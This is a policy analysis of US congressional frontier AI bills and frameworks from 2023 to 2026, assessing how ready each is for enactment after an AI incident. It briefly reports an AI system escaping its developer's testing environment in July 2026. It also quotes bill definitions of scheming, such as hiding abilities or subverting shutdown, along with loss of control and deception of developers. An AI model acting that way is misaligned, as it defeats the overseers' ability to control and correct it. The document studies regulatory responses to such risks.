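# How ready federal frontier AI bills of 2023 to 2026 are for enactment after a serious AI incident

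## The bills and how Congress passes one

Frontier AI bills are proposals in the US Congress to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop. Most of the bills define these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one, and the usual threshold is 10^26 operations. Members of Congress have written such bills since 2023, but none had become law by 6 December 2026, despite Congress's interest in AI. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that dozens of AI measures were before the two chambers in September, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow.

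If an AI system caused serious harm next month, which existing bills could Congress pass, and what would the new law do? Some sponsors already cite the risk of another incident as a reason to legislate. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in the summer of 2026 that "Congress needs to act before the next major incident" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*). If Congress waits until after an incident, it will be in a hurry and have little time to write a technical statute from scratch, so it will most likely turn to existing bills.

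In July 2026, an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment, and House members introduced two frontier AI bills the same week. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape as a reason for one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan and Obernolte, a California Republican, had published a draft in early June and spent seven weeks revising it, so the incident gave supporters a new argument for a bill that was already mostly written.

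### From introduction to signature

Any member of either chamber can introduce a bill without permission. The bill then gets a number, which starts with H.R. in the House of Representatives and S. in the Senate. Before introducing a bill, some sponsors publish its text for comment as a discussion draft.

The chamber then refers the bill to the committee or committees that handle its subject. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an entry in a public bill-tracking database, listed no further step as of early September.

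Most bills never get past committee. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Sen. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a markup before the August 2026 recess and said he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

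A committee's approval does not guarantee a vote of the whole chamber. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The majority party's leaders control the House schedule. A bill they bring up in the ordinary way needs a simple majority to pass. They can also use a faster procedure that allows little debate and no floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting.

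Bills are harder to pass in the Senate. Final passage there also takes a simple majority, but any senator can hold up the vote, and ending debate over an objection takes 60 of the 100 senators. Republicans held 53 seats after the 2024 elections, so they need at least seven votes from outside their party. The Senate exempts certain budget bills from the 60-vote requirement, but its rules limit those bills to taxing and spending, and a testing or licensing regime for AI would hardly qualify.

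Signs of momentum can mislead at this stage. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within days. Five days later, in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) described three Senate efforts, from Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, with no timetable for a vote on any of them.

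If both chambers pass a bill, they must still agree on identical wording before it goes to the President. The President can sign it or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The President might not sign an AI bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

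Sponsors can bypass much of the queue by attaching their text to a must-pass bill, one that Congress enacts every year, such as the defense authorization. The people negotiating the larger bill must still agree to the text, but it no longer needs its own floor time.

All of these steps must happen within one two-year Congress. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then dies. A member can reintroduce the same text the next day, but the bill gets a new number and a new referral, cosponsors have to sign on again, and any committee vote it won no longer counts.

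If an incident happened in mid-January, Congress could not pass any of today's bills until a member had reintroduced it. Reintroduction takes a day, so this is a small obstacle for a bill whose text is finished. It matters more for a bill whose main advantage was its progress through committee.

A bill introduced late in one Congress can serve as a draft for the next. Sen. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) with four cosponsors on 19 December 2024. It went to the Commerce Committee 15 days before that Congress ended, too late for anyone to expect it to pass. Romney, who was about to leave the Senate, said in the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that he hoped it would be a "starting point for discussion"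 for the next Congress and the incoming administration. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, with a month left in that Congress, and it is probably best read the same way, as a text for 2027.

### Four tests of readiness

Readiness here means how close a bill is to working law. It has four parts:

- Text: whether complete statutory language exists, which Congress could put to a vote as it stands.
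- Support: whether the bill has enough backing in both parties, and among the leaders who control the calendar, to pass both chambers and get the President's signature.
- Fit to the event: whether the bill's definitions and powers reach the model, the developer and the kind of harm involved in the incident.
- Lead time: how long after enactment the first duty or power takes effect.

A bill can do well on one test and badly on another. Cruz is negotiating a draft with two other senators, with the Senate majority leader taking part. That is about as much support as a bill can have at that stage, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

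How well a bill fits an incident depends on its scope and definitions. The Romney bill covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, so it would suit the aftermath of an attack with an engineered virus but would offer little if automated trading agents set off a financial crash. Much of the July FRONTIER Act depends instead on the term "catastrophic risk". The bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. An accident that killed ten people would be a smaller harm than those the bill mainly addresses. However, the bill's definition of a critical safety incident is wider and includes loss of control, which roughly means an AI system acting outside the control of its developer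 or user.

Lead time is the easiest test to overlook because it covers work that comes after a bill is signed. If the July FRONTIER Act became law, the government would then have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that the SAFE AI Act, a newer House draft, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, while most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. If the President signed the bill at the end of January 2027, most of its safety requirements would start at the end of July 2028. In an emergency, Congress might at first need only the halting power, but that power would not make the next model safer before its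 release.

### The bills compared

The table covers the bills and drafts that come closest to a general law on frontier models, plus one narrower bill on shutting models down. Letters after a name show the party and state.

| Bill | Form and number | Date | Sponsors | Purpose | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill (Preserving American Dominance in AI Act) | Senate bill, S. 5616 | 19 December 2024 | Romney (R-UT), Reed (D-RI), Moran (R-KS), King (I-ME), Hassan (D-NH) | Create a Commerce Department office to review frontier models for weapons and cyber risks before release | S. 5616 died on 3 January 2025 |
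| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (AI Risk Evaluation Act) | Senate bill, S. 2938 | 29 September 2025 | Hawley (R-MO), Blumenthal (D-CT) | Make developers go through an Energy Department evaluation program before deployment | Pending in the Senate |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | 4 June 2026 | Obernolte (R-CA), Trahan (D-MA) | Set national AI rules and override some state laws for three years | Draft only; its frontier part became H.R. 9925 |
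| July FRONTIER Act | House bill, H.R. 9925 | 23 July 2026 | Obernolte (R-CA), Trahan (D-MA), Houchin (R-IN), Peters (D-CA), Franklin (R-FL), Subramanyam (D-VA) | Require safety plans, outside audits and incident reports from the largest developers | Pending in the House |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Later version of H.R. 9925 | Autumn 2026 | Trahan (D-MA) | Set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones | Public; Obernolte in talks but not formally on it |
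| Lieu-Moran bill (AI Kill Switch Act) | House bill | 23 July 2026 | Lieu (D-CA), Moran (R-TX) | Make developers keep the ability to shut models down, and let Homeland Security order it | Pending in the House |
| Senate draft | Unpublished draft | Press reports of September 2026 | Negotiators: Thune (R-SD), Cruz (R-TX), Klobuchar (D-MN) | Impose a duty to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases | In negotiation, with no public text, at last report in September |
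| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | 3 December 2026 | Schiff (D-CA) | Require government approval before the release of an advanced model | Pending in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Outline 19 November 2026; draft early December | Jacobs (D-CA), Maloy (R-UT), Beyer (D-VA) | Place government evaluators inside AI companies and set binding safety standards | Draft; not yet before either chamber |

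Three of these rows are successive versions of one text. The Great American AI Act was a 269-page draft that covered much more than frontier models. Its best-known feature, preemption (the overriding of state laws by federal law), shaped its reception. In July the lawyer Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so much state law.

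The sponsors then separated the frontier provisions from the rest of the draft, narrowed the preemption and introduced the result in July as the FRONTIER Act. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* remarked that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. The changes won over at least one opponent, the consumer group Public Knowledge. Discussion drafts are ordinarily used to draw out objections in this way, and circulating one before an emergency leaves time to address them.

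The partnership has since become less certain. Trahan has said she is still talking with Obernolte about the revised version, but Hashim and colleagues noted that he had not formally joined it as of 4 December. The older July text, backed by three Republicans and three Democrats, may therefore have stronger support than the revised version.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes from a different line. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* described a program at the Department of Energy that would collect data on dangers such as loss of control, and developers could not deploy an advanced system until they had complied with it. Only the Lieu-Moran bill puts Homeland Security in charge. Its sponsors would let the department's Secretary order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep.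 Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). (This Moran is Rep. Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The cosponsor of the Romney bill is Sen. Jerry Moran of Kansas.)

Until negotiators publish the text of the Senate draft, it is safer to treat it as separate from the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023, an earlier measure that John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar sponsored together. The draft could be mistaken for a revival of that bill, but their contents look quite different. The 2023 bill set transparency and certification rules for AI systems according to how people use them. According to Stan, citing Reuters' reporting, the draft would apply to the most capable AI models and let a company go to federal court if the government blocked a release.

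Hashim and colleagues rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three newest proposals, ahead of the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, but its one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, leaves it far short of a majority. It may also be the least settled of the three. When its sponsors released their outline, Don Beyer said they were still collecting advice from experts and working with the committees that would handle the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Any bill they introduce in 2027 could differ a lot from the December draft.

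## The Senate roadmap and the House task force report

Besides bills, members of Congress have published four documents since 2023 that describe what a law on advanced AI might contain. Two are short frameworks by small groups of senators, from September 2023 and April 2024. The other two, the Senate AI working group's roadmap of May 2024 and the House AI task force's report of December 2024, are longer and had the backing of party leaders.

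Congress could not vote on any of the four documents because none contains statutory language. But they do not expire when a Congress ends, so a committee writing a law after an incident could still draw on one. The more the members had already decided, the more work that would save.

### Two frameworks by groups of senators

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology when they published their framework in September 2023. It has only five paragraphs but is the most definite of the four documents. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a public archive of AI laws and proposals, starts with licensing by an independent oversight body. Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition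 would have to register with that body. To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants and would keep a public database that included significant incidents.

The two senators also wanted victims to be able to sue AI companies, and they wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. They suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the new body, but did not address whether states could keep their own AI laws.

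Even this framework leaves a drafter with a lot to do. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license but doesn't define which models would. By 2026, a threshold set at GPT-4's level would have covered a great many developers. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, pointed out that the government would first have to define the key elements of what it was licensing.

In April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent the leaders of the Senate working group a narrower framework that dealt only with the largest frontier models and only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. According to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the government would oversee the hardware, development and deployment of these models and periodically reassess the safeguards. The senators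 did not settle who would do this. Their release mentions "an agency or federal coordinating body", and AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) also describes several potential overseers.

The senators asked the public for comments by 17 May. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, objected to the focus on misuse. It urged the senators to include systems that people fail to control, since these could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. Romney's group kept the narrower focus in its bill that December, although the escape of July 2026 is closer to the risk MIRI described.

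### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

Four senators wrote the roadmap: Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader; Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat; and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They began in the summer of 2023 with three briefings for senators, one of them classified. That autumn they held nine closed-door forums with more than 150 experts. The first included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and union and civil rights leaders.

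The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published the result on 15 May 2024. Its firmest requests concern money, including at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense. On regulation, the senators mostly encouraged "the relevant committees" to consider or explore a subject:

- **Frontier models:** Committees should consider rules based on what an AI system can do. Where tests cannot yet measure this directly, they could look at proxy measures in the meantime.
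- **Testing:** Companies should test their systems in detail and not release any that fall short of industry standards. Committees should work out which circumstances would justify mandatory evaluation before deployment.
- **Incident reporting:** The roadmap has no reporting duty. The nearest thing is a suggestion to explore whether AI needs an information sharing and analysis center, through which companies and the government could exchange warnings about risks.
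- **Liability:** Committees should consider whether existing standards are enough to hold developers, deployers and users accountable for harm.
- **State law:** The senators made no recommendation on preemption.

The Senate roadmap went further on national security. It asked committees to develop one way to decide when powerful AI systems should face export controls, and another to decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should treat it as classified.

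The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024) noted that the roadmap did not call for a comprehensive AI law, a new regulator or a licensing regime. Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, had proposed a licensing body eight months earlier, but the working group did not include it in its list of areas of consensus.

### The House task force report of December 2024

The House started later and involved more members. In February 2024, Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries each appointed twelve members of committees with a stake in AI to a task force, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Jay Obernolte chaired it, with Ted Lieu as co-chair. The task force met 25 times that year, according to The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI* (2025),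 and consulted more than 100 experts.

The report came out on 17 December and is more than 250 pages long, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. It takes a sectoral approach, in which existing agencies would deal with AI in their own fields, such as health care or finance. Frontier models fit less clearly into this approach because they span all the fields. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) notes that the task force did not endorse any specific bill.

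The task force was also cautious about state law. Its members devoted a separate chapter to the arguments about preemption and its legal forms, but recommended only a study of existing rules. NetChoice, a technology industry group, noted that the task force also did not say how Congress should balance state data privacy laws against a federal standard. The members acknowledged that they had not fully explored critical infrastructure, supply chains or law enforcement, as Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) reported. A committee responding to an AI-assisted attack on the power grid would therefore get limited help from the report.

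All 24 members backed the recommendations, which is unusual for a subject this contentious. They probably found it easier to agree because they were not voting on penalties or a regulator's powers. In NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, Obernolte said that the report "will only be effective if future Congresses implement some of the recommendations". That Congress had only a few legislative days left, and nobody knew which recommendations the incoming Trump administration would accept. Even the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that welcomed the report, said that developing appropriate laws would take more work.

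### Too vague, or a starting point for committees?

The Senate roadmap drew far harsher criticism. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected responses from the first days, and those from civil society groups were almost uniformly negative. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted momentum for regulation into a process dominated by companies. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law compared the roadmap to a treadmill. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who took part in one of the forums, thought it telling that the roadmap pleased groups opposed to any AI regulation.

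Many of these critics cared mainly about discrimination and privacy, and a more detailed chapter on frontier models would not have satisfied them. But groups worried about catastrophic risks had a similar complaint. The Future of Life Institute, one of these groups, feared that leaving the policy frameworks to committees would delay legislation until it was too late to be effective. It wanted pre-deployment assessments, audits and licenses for the most advanced models.

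Schumer replied that the roadmap was meant to inform the committees that would write the legislation, and that he expected them to produce bipartisan bills Congress could pass by the end of 2024 (Frazier 2024, *The Road to Regulating AI*). This division of labor is reasonable, since committees have the staff and the jurisdiction to write statutes. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Frazier that she agreed with the roadmap's suggestion to base rules for biological risks on what a system can do rather than on computing power, but she wanted more on liability.

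Schumer's answer is weak. The senators had formed the group because no single committee's jurisdiction covers AI, yet after a year of work they handed the subject back to "the relevant committees", usually without naming them, and asked those committees to agree on shared definitions. Senate committees approved several AI bills in 2024, but Congress enacted no law on frontier models that year. Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Schumer could no longer schedule votes on the committees' bills.

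### What became of the recommendations

Mandatory testing before release is the most developed proposal in bill text, with versions in the Romney bill, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the MONITOR Act. Most of the bills use training compute to decide which models to cover, although the Senate working group preferred to use capabilities and treated proxies such as compute as a temporary measure. Drafters probably kept compute because a developer can calculate it in advance, while nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it is tested.

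The executive branch also arranged for testing without waiting for a statute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before release. The agreements were voluntary, so they did not give the government power to stop a release.

No frontier AI law created the information sharing center, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one under the Department of Homeland Security. An administration can act faster than Congress, but its successor can undo the work just as fast, as with export controls on models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

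The proposal for an independent licensing body has not advanced. Hawley and Blumenthal replaced it with the Energy Department in their 2025 bill, and other sponsors have also turned to existing departments. Using an existing department may well be quicker in an emergency, because a new body would need a budget, a building and staff before it could license anyone. But existing departments lack the independence from the President that the 2023 framework was meant to secure.

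### Would they shorten drafting after an incident?

Nobody has yet had to write a frontier AI law during a crisis, so the best available evidence is how long members of Congress took in ordinary times.

| Starting document | Next text from the same members | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | About two years |
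| Framework by Romney and colleagues, April 2024 | Romney bill, December 2024 | Eight months |
| House task force report, December 2024 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026 | Almost 18 months |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | July FRONTIER Act | Seven weeks |

Blumenthal had hoped to move much faster, with a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The table omits the roadmap because none of the four senators who wrote it sponsors any of the frontier bills or drafts compared earlier.

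These gaps overstate the time that writing takes, because sponsors also spent those months looking for allies or waiting for a good moment. An incident would speed all of that up. Four cases is also a small sample. But the difference between seven weeks and eight months or more is large, and it arose because the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act already had statutory text for critics to correct, while a framework gives critics much less to work on.

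If another model escaped from its developer's test environment, a Senate committee that turned to the roadmap would find support for working out when to require evaluation before deployment. The roadmap does not specify whether that covers a model still in testing, which the committee would need to know first. Its staff would then have to choose an agency, decide which test results should block a release, give the company a way to appeal and set a penalty. The working group left these points open, and they are the ones on which senators and companies are most likely to disagree.

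The narrower framework by Romney and colleagues would have saved more time because they had already chosen to focus on the largest models and a short list of threats. Their bill kept both choices and added radiological weapons to the list. By the end of 2026, though, a committee in a hurry would have little reason to return to any of the four documents, since it could start from an existing bill.

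The House task force may have helped most by training the people who wrote those bills. Obernolte, Lieu and Sara Jacobs all served on it before they sponsored or drafted frontier AI bills. After an incident, the House would at least have several members who had spent a year on the subject and had since tried to legislate on it.

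## Which models, developers and harms the bills cover

A committee that takes up an existing bill after an incident also inherits its definitions. If those definitions don't cover the model, developer or harm involved, the powers in the rest of the bill won't apply.

### The compute threshold

The Romney bill, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the July FRONTIER Act cover only models trained with more than the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the same figure to determine which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but drafters kept the figure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold as deliberately high, so that it covers frontier models and excludes routine commercial AI.

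A common rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are essentially a model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. That gives the 6. Two examples fall on either side of the line:

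- A model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so it is outside all three bills.
- A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it is over the threshold.

Later training could still bring the smaller model to the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act adds the compute from the original training run to that from any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) or other substantial modification. The model would reach the threshold after another 2.8 × 10^25 operations, about 39% of the first run. The Romney bill counts the "total quantity" of compute, which probably has the same effect. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't address later training, so a developer just under the threshold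 could dispute whether it counts.

The rule of thumb is easy to misapply because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold.

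The bills differ more on what kind of model they cover. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, applies to any AI system above the threshold, even one specialized for weather forecasting. The July FRONTIER Act covers only foundation models, meaning models that are trained on broad data, produce general output and can be adapted by users to many tasks. The Romney bill covers general-purpose models and specialized ones that produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.

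The threshold excludes nearly all of that last group. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the same formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. A biology model would need about 45 times as many for the Romney bill to apply. Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but none of the three bills includes it.

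Drafters can also define coverage without a fixed number. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a narrower bill by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, begins with a provision for designating the models it covers. Designation can include a dangerous model that any formula would miss, but developers have no duties until someone makes the list.

### Developers and their size

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system. The Romney bill applies to anyone who develops, trains, fine-tunes or creates a covered model. Under both bills, a company becomes a developer when it takes steps to start the training run. The July FRONTIER Act also includes a company that has begun training but not finished.

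These definitions lead to different or unclear results when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions. The Romney bill would make the firm a developer because any fine-tuning is enough, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would do so only if the change was substantial. The firm's status under the July FRONTIER Act is unclear. The Act's compute total includes the original training run, but the sentence refers to later work that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" and doesn't settle whether the same company must have done both. If the original run counts toward the firm's total, the firm could become a frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning.

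Only the July FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size. It measures size by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

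Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The lightest duties are to report serious incidents and publish information about new models. Only the top tier must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private assessor.

A developer has to meet both figures to move up a tier. A laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier even if it had spent $4 billion on research, however capable its model. A firm with healthy sales could also stay there because its spending was too low. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common choice for training, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Research and failed runs would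 add a good deal, but a company could still train a frontier model for far less than $1 billion.

The July bill's lowest tier improves on the June draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft applied its $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer, so a company that earned less would have had no duties as a frontier developer. The July bill, like California's and New York's laws, uses revenue only to identify large developers.

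Two drafting errors could matter if Congress passed the July text unchanged. The bill counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, so that a rich parent company can't avoid coverage by using a small subsidiary. However, it defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary", where laws of this kind usually say "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the definition leaves out a parent that owns its AI developer directly, which is the most common arrangement. Several cross-references also cite lettered subsections of the definitions section, but its entries are numbered. Staff could correct both errors in a few minutes at a markup, but if a chamber skipped the markup to save time, they might become law.

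### Before release and inside the company

The Romney bill covers only models "accessible to users in the United States", but its main power is a review before release, when the public cannot yet use the model. Read literally, the bill would not cover the models that the review is meant for.

A court would probably avoid that result. The bill also applies to people taking steps to start training a covered model, which makes sense only if a model can qualify before anyone uses it. The government could argue that the developer's own employees are users. But a company facing a ban on its most valuable product would have a strong reason to challenge this reading in court, and the litigation could take longer than the emergency. Changing the phrase to "is, or is intended to be, accessible" would remove the doubt.

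The Romney and Hawley-Blumenthal bills define "deploy" in almost the same words, as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a model outside the developer's custody. A company that uses a model only for its own research has therefore not deployed it, and the ban on unapproved deployment would not apply even if the company had thousands of copies working on its own software. Jacobs has complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", which a model can do before its developer has released it to anyone.

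The gap is narrower in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which requires developers to take part in the Energy Department's testing program and hand over information on request, even if they never deploy a model. The department could therefore ask for an internal model's code and weights, but the bill does not stop the company from using that model during testing.

The same definition of "deploy" may also cover safety testing by outside laboratories, which the sponsors would want to encourage. A developer that lets an outside laboratory test an unreleased model for dangers has arguably provided access outside its custody. The July FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation.

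FRONTIER's definition of "deploy" also leaves out internal use, because it covers only access for third parties. FRONTIER differs in that several of its duties don't depend on deployment. Under the bill, catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Large developers must explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, and by default they must send the government a summary of the risks of internal use every three months. The IVOs that assess the very large developers must also examine internal use.

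Of the newer bills, the SAFE AI Act addresses internal deployment most directly. Hashim and colleagues report that it would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment, and that the MONITOR Act would require approval for the release of an advanced model.

### Harms and incidents

The bills' definitions of harm do different jobs. Some decide what the government tests for, and others decide when a company must report.

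| Bill and term | What it includes | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Romney bill: the risks under review | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats | None, but the risk must be to national security before the government can block a release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill: adverse AI incident | Loss of control, scheming, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, damage to civil liberties and markets, and attempts at any of these | None |
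| July FRONTIER Act: catastrophic risk | Help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or serious crimes, and evasion of control | A foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| July FRONTIER Act: critical safety incident | Theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control, deception of the developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk | Only for the last of these |

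The Romney bill forbids the new office to require evaluations for any risk not on the bill's list. If a model escaped its developer's control without posing a weapons or cyber threat, the office could only discuss it in a study of new risks, due within three years of enactment.

A model must also increase a listed risk above a baseline of what a person could do without access to a covered model. That baseline includes any help available from smaller models. Suppose a free model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can explain most of the steps for making a toxin. A larger model that gives the same help would not raise the risk above the baseline, so the office would have little ground for blocking it. As small models improve, it gets easier for large ones to stay within the baseline.

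Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is much broader. Its "adverse AI incident" can involve any AI system and includes a "loss-of-control scenario", which has seven alternative parts. One is that a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A shop's chatbot would fit that description if it gave a refund two days after the deadline. Other parts cover a system that behaves contrary to its programming or operates beyond its intended scope, and either could describe an ordinary software bug. Only the last part mentions harm. It covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". A lawyer could argue that "otherwise" applies the harm requirement to the first six parts too, but the wording doesn't make that clear.

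The broad definition causes few problems in its own bill. The Energy Department has to collect data on how likely such incidents are, and the breadth lets it test for more things. Companies don't have to report each incident or pay a fine for it. But a committee in a hurry might copy the definition into a reporting duty or a power to shut models down. Developers would then have to report thousands of trivial faults, and officials could miss the serious ones.

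The bill's definition of scheming is more useful. It covers behavior by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, such as hiding its abilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. It makes no exception for behavior during tests, so it suits a testing program. Hawley and Blumenthal also define artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously on broad objectives for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks and potentially modify itself to escape control. That term affects only the advice the Energy Department must give Congress.

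The July FRONTIER Act ties catastrophic risk to three kinds of event:

- A model gives help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and that help isn't publicly available.
- With no meaningful human oversight, a model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- A model evades the control of its developer or user.

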